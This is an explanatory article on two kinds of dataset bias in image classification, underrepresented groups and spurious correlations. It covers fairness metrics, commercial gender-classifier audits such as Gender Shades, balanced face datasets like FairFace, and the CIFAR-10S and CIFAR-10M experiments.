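# Type I and Type II dataset bias in image classification: underrepresented groups and spurious correlations

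## What the two types of bias are and how they are measured

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or dog, or healthy lung or diseased lung. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of images labelled with their correct classes. A network can classify most images correctly and still do worse on some groups of images or people than on others. Researchers call this bias and trace much of it to the training set, particularly to two defects. First, the set may contain too few images of a group for the network to learn to classify that group well. Second, a property that is irrelevant to the class may be correlated with it. For example, if nearly all the waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water, a network can score well by recognising water. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025)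 named the resulting problems Type I bias and Type II bias, respectively, in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*. These terms are unrelated to Type I and Type II errors in statistics, which are false alarms and misses.

### What a classifier learns from

An image's label, $Y$, is its correct class, and its prediction, $\hat Y$, is the class the model assigns. An attribute, $A$, is some other property of the image, such as the background, whether the picture is in colour, or the sex or skin type of the person in it. All images with the same attribute value form an attribute group, whatever their labels. Images that share both a label and an attribute value form a cell, such as waterbirds on land, so two labels and two attribute values give four cells.

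Inside the network, a feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score for each class. The prediction is normally the class with the highest score. Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to make its average error over the training set as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

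Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct answer. The formula does not include $A$, but grouping its terms by cell shows that it equals the sum of each cell's average loss multiplied by that cell's share of the images. A cell with 2% of the images carries 2% of the weight, so failing on it raises the overall average very little. Training also favors any cue that lowers the average, even one that will stop working on images from another source. A cue that predicts the label in the training set but not reliably outside it is called a shortcut.

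### Skewed data and unequal models

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dataset bias, which is skew in the data, from model bias, which appears in the trained model's behavior. In a biased dataset, images with $A=a$ may be scarce, or $A$ may correlate with $Y$. In a biased model, accuracy may differ between attribute groups, or predictions may depend on $A$.

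The usual account is that scarcity of a group in the training data causes uneven accuracy across groups, and that a spurious correlation between an attribute and the class label causes predictions that depend on the attribute. These effects often occur, but not always.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation on artificial data with adjustable defects. Removing members of a group at random had no effect on the fairness measures or on overall performance, apart from degenerate cases. Large gaps appeared when the chance of removal depended on another variable in the data. Because the data were not photographs, the result is little help in judging how few faces a face classifier needs. It does show that a group can be underrepresented without being harmed. If the same rule works for every group, a model can learn it from the majority's examples.

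*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment with disease classifiers that points to the same mechanism, using a different defect. The experimenters relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, then tested them all on clean data. Where a model could not easily tell from the image which group a person belonged to (an AUC below 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), performance did not fall significantly. Performance in the mislabelled group mostly recovered because the model applied the correct rule from the other group to both. As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance in the mislabelled group fell further.

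Li and colleagues point to face-recognition work that found uneven accuracy even after training on balanced groups. Some groups may be harder to classify, or a group may have as many images as the others but too little variety. An accuracy gap is therefore evidence about the model, and only indirect evidence of a shortage in the data.

### The two definitions

Li and colleagues define both biases by what the model does. A model has Type I bias if

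$$\sup_{a,a'\in\mathcal{A},\; d\in\mathcal{M}} \big|\, d(\hat Y, Y \mid A=a) - d(\hat Y, Y \mid A=a') \,\big| > 0$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attribute values, $d$ is a measure of performance that compares predictions with labels, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all such measures: accuracy, error rate, true-positive rate and so on. The supremum ("sup") picks out the largest difference that any pair of groups shows on any measure. A model has Type II bias if

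$$\sup_{a,a'\in\mathcal{A}} \big|\, P(\hat Y \mid A=a) - P(\hat Y \mid A=a') \,\big| > 0$$

that is, if the model hands out its predictions in different proportions to different groups. The visible difference between the formulas is that $Y$ appears only in the one for Type I. The authors' stock example of Type I bias is a face-recognition system that performs worse for one demographic group. Their example of Type II bias is a bank's system that approves loans more often for one group.

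Taken literally, these conditions mean that almost every real classifier has both biases, because any difference above zero counts, and for Type I a difference on a single measure is enough. Li and colleagues accept this because they think fairness, the exact absence of bias, should be a strict ideal. In practice, people ask how large the gap is.

The formulas deliberately leave out causes because researchers still dispute them in some cases. The likely causes are listed separately, and combining them with the measured effects gives a working definition of each type. Type I bias is lower accuracy for a group that has too few training images. Type II bias is when predictions depend on the attribute $A$ because it is correlated with the label $Y$ in the training set.

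The distinction is older than the names "Type I" and "Type II". *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms "minority group bias" and "sensitive attribute bias". *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses "underrepresentation" and "spurious correlations". *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) uses "representational" and "stereotypical" bias, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "attribute imbalance" and "spurious correlations".

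These pairs of terms are only near-synonyms. Representational and stereotypical bias are properties of a dataset, so one can measure them before training a model. Representational bias concerns only how many people of each kind the dataset contains, so measuring it doesn't require class labels. Stereotypical bias concerns who appears in which class, for example too many women among the happy faces. Yang and colleagues describe a change between training and test data, where an attribute is rare, or correlates with the label, in training but not in testing. For Wang and Russakovsky, the underrepresented group can be one appearance of an object, such as bar soap in a dataset full of pump bottles. For Stone and colleagues, the minority group may be a rare combination of attributes. A reader who translates any of these terms into Type I or Type II should check whether the original paper measured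 the data or the model.

### Four hundred papers and one word

The new names were coined because "bias" alone no longer made clear which problem a paper was about. Li and colleagues searched for "bias" or "fair" in the titles of papers from four conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT) up to February 2025, then followed citations in both directions to find papers published elsewhere. They excluded unrelated senses of the word, such as inductive bias, and sorted the resulting 415 papers by problem statement and method of evaluation. They counted 253 papers on Type I bias, 284 on Type II and 25 surveys; the total exceeds 415 because some papers deal with both types. All the Type I papers assumed a known, labeled attribute, but in 38 of the Type II papers the attribute was unlabeled or unknown. *Fairness and Disentanglement* (2025), a journal version of the review in *Transactions on Machine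 Learning Research*, covers the same 415 papers.

The confusions the review documents include mismatched motivations and inconsistent terminology. By its account, a 2018 paper by Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker addresses Type II bias but is motivated by the uneven accuracy of face recognition, which is Type I. A 2022 paper by Salvador and colleagues addresses uneven accuracy in face verification but cites the Alvi paper and is motivated by correlations in facial attribute classification, which are Type II. Among the papers the review tabulates, two use "dataset bias" to mean Type I bias and two others use it to mean Type II.

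The two types may be confused partly for historical reasons, though this is conjecture. Early work on fairness asked whether decisions about credit or jobs depended on sex or race, which is the Type II question. Once neural networks arrived and were judged mainly by accuracy, people began to ask whether accuracy was equal across groups, and they called this bias too. Researchers in different fields also worry about different things. In face recognition, the label is a person's identity, and each identity in the data normally goes with one sex, so predictions are bound to depend on sex. Researchers in that field don't regard this dependence as a fault and worry only about uneven accuracy. Finally, some methods for both problems remove information about the attribute from the network, which makes the problems look alike.

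Recent papers still use "bias" in different senses. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) measures "bias" by how unevenly a model performs across subgroups, and introduces a new metric to do so. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) calls a training distribution "biased" when an attribute correlates with the class but has no causal relation to it.

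### Measuring a model

Five measures of model behaviour recur in this literature. For two attribute groups $a$ and $b$, the accuracy gap is

$$\big|P(\hat Y = Y \mid A=a) - P(\hat Y = Y \mid A=b)\big|$$

With more than two groups, researchers report the largest difference between any two, or the standard deviation of accuracy across all of them.

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, which can be measured separately by calling one class positive (say, "diseased") and the other negative. The true-positive rate of group $a$ is $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$, the share of its positives that the model recognises. The false-positive rate is $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$, the share of its negatives that the model wrongly calls positive. The true-positive-rate gap and the false-positive-rate gap are the differences in these rates between attribute groups. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero;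 equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires only the true-positive-rate gap to be zero. With more than two classes, each class is treated as positive in turn. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues then take the largest gap between any two groups for each class and average over the classes.

Both rates also depend on the threshold, the score above which the model predicts "positive", so a gap in either rate is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported. Wang and Russakovsky set the threshold so that the model predicts a class as often as the class occurs, and they warn that changing thresholds after training can change a gap in false-positive rates.

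The demographic parity gap ignores right and wrong altogether:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)\big|$$

It is the quantity inside the definition of Type II bias, for a single class. (Even a perfect classifier has such a gap when the groups' base rates, the shares that truly belong to the class, are different.)

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst:

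$$\min_{y,\,a}\; P(\hat Y=y \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

The name is confusing because "group" here means a cell, such as waterbirds on land, not an attribute group. But it is established, and Yang and colleagues call the measure the field's gold standard.

All five measures require the attribute value of each test image, and all except the demographic parity gap also require the image's correct label.

Researchers disagree about which type of bias the true- and false-positive-rate gaps measure. Li and colleagues class them as measures of Type I bias, since they are computed by comparing predictions with labels, and object to using them for Type II. Wang and Russakovsky, however, use the false-positive-rate gap to measure the effect of spurious correlations, reasoning that a classifier that has wrongly learned to associate eye bags with women will report eye bags on women who have none. That seems right,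 but other faults can produce the same gap.

### Measuring a dataset

Yang and colleagues measure the skew of a training set before any model is trained, using normalised entropy for imbalance and normalised mutual information for correlation.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about the value of a variable. For the attribute it is $H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of images with value $a$. Dividing by its largest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1:

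$$\text{normalised entropy of } A = \frac{H(A)}{\log k}$$

with $k$ the number of attribute values that occur. A value of 1 means equal shares, and a value near 0 means that one attribute group makes up almost the whole set. Low normalised entropy is the mark of scarcity.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

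If attribute and label are independent, then $p(a,y)=p(a)\,p(y)$ in every cell, each logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. The normalised version is

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

which reaches 1 when each variable determines the other. There is a trap here for anyone comparing figures across papers. The normalised mutual information of Dominguez-Catena and colleagues has a different denominator, the joint entropy of $A$ and $Y$, and gives lower values for the same partly correlated data.

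### Two sets of 10,000 images

A hypothetical example illustrates what these numbers measure. Two training sets each contain 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each of two classes, and the attribute is whether an image is grey or in colour. In the scarce set, 5% of each class is grey. In the correlated set, 5% of class 1 and 95% of class 2 are grey.

| | Class 1, colour | Class 1, grey | Class 2, colour | Class 2, grey |
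|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce set | 4,750 | 250 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Correlated set | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 4,750 |

The proportions are realistic. Stone and colleagues trained networks on photographs greyed in a similar way. A 95% match between attribute and label is also still a common benchmark setting. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses this setting for coloured digits, for birds on matching backgrounds, and for hair colour and sex in celebrity portraits.

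The rarest cells hold 250 images in both sets, so somebody who looked only for small cells would find the two equally bad. The entropy is what separates them. In the scarce set 500 images out of 10,000 are grey, and with logarithms to base 2

$$H(A) = -0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29$$

The entropy for two groups is at most 1, so the normalised entropy is also 0.29. In the correlated set, exactly half the images are grey, so the normalised entropy is 1 and the set is perfectly balanced by this measure.

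Mutual information comes out the other way. In the scarce set the share of grey images is the same in both classes, so colour carries no information about the class and the value is 0. In the correlated set, the uncertainty about whether an image is grey is 1 bit before one knows its class and 0.29 bits afterwards. The mutual information is the difference, 0.71. Since $H(A)$ and $H(Y)$ are both 1, the normalised value is 0.71 as well. (With the joint entropy as denominator it would be 0.55.)

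A network that learns to classify by colour alone can do no better than guessing in the scarce set, with 50% accuracy. In the correlated set, the rule "grey means class 2, colour means class 1" is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 images, or 95%, regardless of what the pictures show. The 9,500 images that follow the correlation are called bias-aligned, and the 500 that break it are called bias-conflicting. By Bayes' rule, seeing that an image is grey multiplies the odds of class 2 against class 1 by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in the correlated set, and by 1 in the scarce set, where colour gives no information about class.

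Now suppose that training goes as badly as each set invites. On the scarce set it yields a model that is perfect on colour images and tosses a fair coin on grey ones. That model still gets about 97.5% of its training images right, so the average hardly registers the failure. On the correlated set training yields the colour-only rule. Real networks are seldom so extreme, but the extremes make the arithmetic easy. Test both on new images with all four cells equally large, and count class 2 as positive:

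| Measure | Needs correct labels | Perfect on colour, guesses on grey | Looks only at colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | yes | 50 points | 0 |
| True-positive-rate gap | yes | 50 points | 100 points |
| False-positive-rate gap | yes | 50 points | 100 points |
| Demographic parity gap | no | 0 | 100 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | yes | 50% | 0% |

The accuracy gap detects the model that guesses on grey images but not the colour-only rule, which is right on half the images in each group (class 2 among the grey images and class 1 among the colour images). The demographic parity gap detects the colour-only rule but not the guessing model, because random guessing assigns half the grey images to each class, the same proportion as for the colour images.

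The remaining measures detect bias in both models but don't identify which type. They also reveal a flaw in the definitions. A true-positive rate is one of the performance measures in $\mathcal{M}$, so the colour-only rule has Type I bias as well as Type II. Comparing the accuracy gap with the demographic parity gap does at least distinguish these two models.

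## Commercial gender classifiers and balanced face datasets

The standard example of Type I bias comes from gender classification, in which software labels the person in a photograph as either female or male. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products and found that all of them failed most often on women with darker skin.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru needed a test set with enough people of each combination of gender and skin type, so they built one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The members came from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), which gave a wide range of skin colour. All six countries rank high for their share of women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and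 types I to III were counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Each of the four groups held between 21% and 30% of the people.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which is based in China. The table shows each product's error rate for each group.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
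| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper labels its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of positive predictions that are correct. The totals only add up if the figures are the share of each cell that the product got right.)

All three products were 12 to 19 percentage points less accurate on darker faces than on lighter ones, though a customer who saw only the last column would have thought them fairly good. Darker women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for well over half of each product's errors.

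Differences in photo quality might have explained the pattern, since the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of good and consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this group and no one else.

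The audit could not establish why the classifiers did worse on darker women, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did measure the make-up of two public test sets. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age. Darker women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively. A classifier could therefore score well on the usual tests while misclassifying many darker women. Training sets gathered in similar ways probably had a similar skew, but this is an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that the training data lacked.

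### Later audits

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the subgroups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women.

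So the gap was not a fixed property of the photographs or of darker faces. It is less clear whether better training data closed it, because Microsoft and IBM both stressed the importance of data but neither published enough to separate the effect of new data from that of other changes. Part of the improvement may also be specific to this test. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) measured 95.9% accuracy for Microsoft and 96.7% for Amazon on the darker women among the parliamentarians, but warned that the companies might by then have trained on the portraits. On MORPH, a separate collection of police mugshots, Amazon's accuracy was 92.9% for African-American women and 99.5% for white men, and Microsoft's was 96.3% and 99.8%.

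*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024), a more recent audit, collected photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries or regions. It tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on the original photographs and on noisy, blurred, grey and masked versions. Accuracy ranged from 98.2% for Microsoft to 38.1% for Face++. Face++ also had the largest gap between men and women of any commercial product, at 38.5 points among players from the Global South and 10 points among those from the Global North. The audit grouped players by region, which tracks skin type only roughly, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They do suggest that good results on parliamentary portraits are weak evidence of good results on other photographs.

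### Why scarcity causes error

A shortage of images from one group does harm mainly when that group needs its own classification rule. The previous section's simulation suggested that the shortage does little harm when one rule works for everyone.

Take a hypothetical network that reduces each face to a single number, $x$, and answers "female" when $x$ is above a threshold $t$. In the majority group, $x$ averages 1.5 for women and −1.5 for men. In the minority group every value is 1.5 lower, so women average 0 and men −3. Let all the values follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and let each group contain as many women as men. The two groups are then equally easy to classify, but the best threshold is 0 for the majority and −1.5 for the minority. If the network has only one threshold, training picks the $t$ that minimises

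$$(1-p)\,E_{\text{maj}}(t) + p\,E_{\text{min}}(t)$$

where $p$ is the minority's share of the images and each $E$ is a group's error rate.

| Minority's share | Best single threshold | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 6.7% | 24.0% |
| 20% | −0.25 | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| 50% | −0.75 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 0 and −1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When the minority's share is 5%, the threshold is almost exactly the best one for the majority. The rule then misclassifies 48% of minority women as men but almost no minority men as women. Face++ showed the same pattern in 2017, with error rates of 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.7% for darker-skinned men.

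Giving the groups equal shares of the training data closes the gap, but partly by lowering accuracy on the majority. Classifying both groups well requires separate thresholds, so the network must be able to tell the groups apart and must be trained on enough minority examples to place the second threshold. If it places that threshold midway between the averages of $m$ women and $m$ men, its standard error is $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 0.5 for two of each and 0.05 for 200 of each.

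A couple of hundred faces would be enough if the network only had to learn a threshold, but a real network also has to learn the features, which takes far more data. If the cues that separate women from men in the minority group are rare in the training data, learning them barely lowers the average loss, and the feature extractor may never learn them. In that case, adjusting the threshold cannot compensate for the missing features.

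### What rebalancing and new data can add

The easiest remedy is to give the scarce images more influence in training. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that is larger for scarcer groups. Resampling includes the scarce images in training more often. On average the two have the same effect on the training objective, and in the example above either would move the threshold from its value in the first row of the table to its value in the third. But neither adds information. A network trained on 250 faces, repeated nineteen times each, still has only 250 different faces to learn from, and a large network can memorise them.

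Which groups get the extra weight also matters. Qiu and colleagues trained their own classifier on 466,256 images from eight datasets, weighting the loss to compensate for unequal numbers of women and men. On the parliamentarians, it classified 97.3% of lighter women and 80.4% of darker women correctly. If a shortage of darker women in the training data caused this gap, weighting by sex could not correct for it.

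Synthetic images can add variety to a dataset. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* reports that researchers have used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make extra examples of a scarce class. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) decided against using such networks to alter faces because the networks had been trained on skewed celebrity datasets and tended to change several attributes at once. Generators are much better now, but one trained on few faces from a group still has little to base new ones on.

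Collecting new photographs avoids this problem, and the best-known attempt is *FairFace*. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) gathered 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They first labelled 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they took from each country, and stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Three paid workers judged the race, sex and age group of every face, and a label was kept if at least two agreed.

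They then trained the same kind of network on FairFace and on three older datasets, and tested all the models on tweets, press photographs and pictures of protests. The FairFace model's gender classification accuracy differed by less than one percentage point both between men and women and between White and non-White faces. A model trained on LFWA+, a set of newspaper photographs, had a gap of 32 points between men and women. Dataset size does not explain the result, because models trained on only 9,000 or 18,000 FairFace images did better than one trained on CelebA, a set of some 200,000 celebrity portraits.

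The FairFace results are good evidence that better data helps, but they show less clearly that racial balance caused the improvement. FairFace also used everyday snapshots of ordinary people instead of photos of celebrities, which may have mattered as much. Isolating the effect of balance would require varying the racial mix while drawing all the images from a single source.

Collecting more data may not fix the underrepresentation of the scarcest groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo found so few Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders that they left these groups out. A dataset balanced on one attribute can also be uneven across combinations of attributes. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age bands into five, and the resulting groups by race and age were uneven. Even a purpose-built collection can be unbalanced, as in the 2024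 audit, where 86% of the cricketers were men. Jaiswal and colleagues still used that collection to retrain DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, and in one setting cut the gap between men and women from 50 points to 1.5.

### Gaps that survive balanced data

If underrepresentation fully explained the accuracy gap, training on equal numbers from each group should close it. The most direct tests of this come from face recognition, which is a different task. A gender classifier assigns one image to one of two classes, while a face-recognition system judges whether two images show the same person. A recognition system can therefore match two strangers or fail to match two photographs of one person. Errors in one task do not simply carry over to the other. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that a recognition system was less likely to confuse two strangers when a gender classifier had misclassified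 one of them.

Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built a training set of 1.3 million photographs, with about 7,000 celebrities from each of four groups, which they call Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. They compared it with a set of 2 million photographs that roughly matches the make-up of the world's population. The table gives accuracy in per cent with two training losses: softmax, the standard classification loss, and ArcFace, which pushes the model's representations of different people's faces further apart.

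| Training set and loss | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population, softmax | 95.6 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Balanced, softmax | 94.2 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| World population, ArcFace | 97.4 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Balanced, ArcFace | 96.2 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Balance narrowed the gaps and did not remove them. With softmax, African accuracy rose by 1.4 points. With ArcFace it hardly moved, and the gap shrank mainly because Caucasian accuracy fell. (The balanced set was also smaller, which may account for some of that fall.)

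In another experiment, Wang and Deng kept the number of celebrities at 12,000 and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, which halved each other group's share from 20% to 10%. Accuracy on African faces fell by 1.2 points, from 84.2% to 83.0%. A group's share matters, but this drop was much smaller than the 5.5-point gap between African and Caucasian faces that existed before the cut.

Image quality is one possible explanation for the remaining accuracy gap. When Wang and Deng blurred the test photographs or added noise to them, models trained on the balanced set became less accurate on both African and Caucasian faces, but accuracy fell further for African faces. Poor photographs would therefore widen a gap, though the experiment does not show that the original photographs of African faces were any worse. Wang and Deng also conclude that some groups are inherently harder for current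 algorithms to recognise.

*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) casts some doubt on that last conclusion. The researchers drew 89 training sets from the same balanced collection, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and varied only the racial mix. A mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group gave more even accuracy across groups than equal quarters did, without lowering average accuracy. The most even accuracy came from 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces. Including equal numbers from each group evidently does not minimize bias.

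Gwilliam and colleagues also noticed that the "balanced" collection was balanced only in numbers. Indian and Asian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs, while African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in both. A group can therefore have its full share of training images even if those images differ from the test images. This kind of mismatch may account for some of the apparent intrinsic difficulty of certain groups.

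### Skin, hair and makeup

An experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues, most of them at IBM, gives a further reason to doubt that counting faces by skin type is enough. They tested IBM's gender classifier on 1,204 parliamentary portraits that closely matched the Gender Shades set. It correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They then used two methods to lighten or darken only the skin in each portrait. Lightening the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women corrected five errors with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second. Skin tone itself hardly affected the results, so the classifier must have been responding to something correlated with it.

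Hair length was an obvious possible explanation, since 29 of the 33 darker women listed as misclassified had short hair. The product correctly classified 75% of short-haired darker women and 92% of long-haired ones. For lighter women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker women, at 72% compared with 46%. If a network learns from its training data that long hair means female, this difference alone will produce an accuracy gap by skin type. An audit by skin type would record the gap as Type I bias, even though it would come from a spurious correlation between hair length and gender.

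If the darker women had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter women, and their accuracy at each length stayed the same, their overall accuracy would rise by about 4 points, leaving a gap of about 11. This estimate is rough because the accuracies by hair length do not quite agree with the overall ones. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and the gap persisted. One of them classified 66.3% of darker women and 80.6% of lighter women correctly. A gap can therefore arise without hair, but the commercial product may still have used hair, since it was a different classifier.

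Muthukumar and colleagues then trained another network on CelebA to find out which features it does use, searching each portrait for the smallest region that alone produced the same prediction. These regions were the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. The researchers suspect that the celebrities' makeup taught the network to associate red lips with women. They also point out that the shape of lips and cheekbones differs between women of European and African descent. Reliance on makeup would be a shortcut (Type II bias), while the difference in face shape would matter because certain faces are underrepresented (Type I). Both explanations involve the same parts of the face, so this method cannot distinguish between them. That would require adding or removing makeup and checking whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did with skin tone.

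*My Kind of Woman* (2024) gives another reason to suspect that some classifiers rely on a conventional look. DeepFace made far more mistakes on women classed as unattractive than on those classed as attractive, while Amazon's product was accurate for both.

The usual measures do not distinguish the two types of bias here either. The Gender Shades figures imply that Face++ classified about 69% of darker faces and 59% of lighter faces as male, although men were slightly less common among the darker faces. Such a demographic parity gap is associated with Type II bias, but the single threshold described earlier also produces one when a group is merely scarce, with women and men equally common in both groups.

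The remedy depends on the cause. If darker faces are scarce in the training set, adding photographs of darker-skinned women should help. If the network relies on long hair and lipstick to identify women, adding photographs of darker-skinned actresses with long hair and lipstick would balance the dataset but leave the shortcut in place. The training set would need to include women of every skin type with short hair and no makeup, and men with long hair.

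## Two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one for each bias

In photographs of faces, skin tone is correlated with hair, makeup and image quality, so it is hard to tell which type of bias a face classifier has. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a bias into an ordinary dataset. Two such datasets, CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10M, are based on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. In both, the bias involves whether an image is grey or in colour. Grey is correlated with the class in CIFAR-10S, which can lead to Type II bias, while in CIFAR-10M grey images are rare but not correlated with the class, which can lead to Type I bias.

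### How the datasets differ

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10S ("S" for "skewed"), made by turning 95% of the images grey in five classes and 5% in the other five. Overall, it has as many grey training images as colour ones. Stone and colleagues later built CIFAR-10M ("M" for "minority") by turning 5% of the images in every class grey.

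The pair resembles the two hypothetical sets of 10,000 images in the first section, but colour is less useful as a shortcut when there are ten classes. With two classes, colour alone gave 95% accuracy. In CIFAR-10S it only narrows ten classes down to a likely five, so a classifier that used nothing else would be right at most 19% of the time. A network still has to learn shapes, but colour shifts the odds between a mostly grey class and a mostly coloured one by a factor of 19, as in the hypothetical set.

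Wang and colleagues used every test photograph twice, once in colour and once in grey. If a model classifies the two copies differently, colour is the only possible cause.

### Standard training on both

| | CIFAR-10S | CIFAR-10M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on colour images | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy on grey images | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| True-positive-rate gap | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

Thong and Snoek (2021) got the 13.1 when they reran the experiment in *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*. They took the absolute difference between the true-positive rates on colour and grey images for each class, then averaged over the ten classes.

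The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10S is only one point because the gaps for individual classes have opposite signs and largely cancel. If every class does better in its usual form, colour or grey, the figures imply that the mostly coloured classes lose about 14 points on grey test images and the mostly grey classes lose about 12 on colour ones. Li and colleagues count the true-positive-rate gap as a measure of Type I bias, but here it reflects a correlation between class and colour.

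Wang and colleagues also trained a network on grey images only. It classified 93.0% of the colour test images correctly without ever having seen a colour image, four points better than the network trained on CIFAR-10S. Half of that network's training images were in colour, so it had more information and did worse. (A network trained entirely on colour images reached 95.1%.)

The comparison between the columns is rough, because the two teams trained their networks with somewhat different settings. The CIFAR-10M network scored 92.1% on colour images and Wang and colleagues' all-colour network scored 95.1%, a difference that greying 5% of the images is unlikely to explain. But the different settings are very unlikely to explain why the gap is 13 points in one case and 1.8 in the other.

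The reported gap of 1.8 is hard to reconcile with the two CIFAR-10M averages, which differ by only 0.5. Stone and colleagues do not define this gap, but elsewhere in the paper they give the same formula as Thong and Snoek, which could explain the mismatch. If cats did 3 points better in colour and ships 2 points better in grey, the averages over the two classes would differ by 0.5, while the mean absolute gap would be 2.5. This explanation is uncertain because the reported gap for their improved model is 0.6, exactly the difference between its averages. Under that formula, this would mean that no class did better in grey.

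### How a network learns a shortcut

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each step. For two classes, let $m$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, and $p$ the probability that the network gives the correct class. With the standard classification loss,

$$\ell = -\log p, \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = 1-p$$

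An image that the network already classifies with 99% confidence therefore has a fiftieth of the influence of one on which it is undecided.

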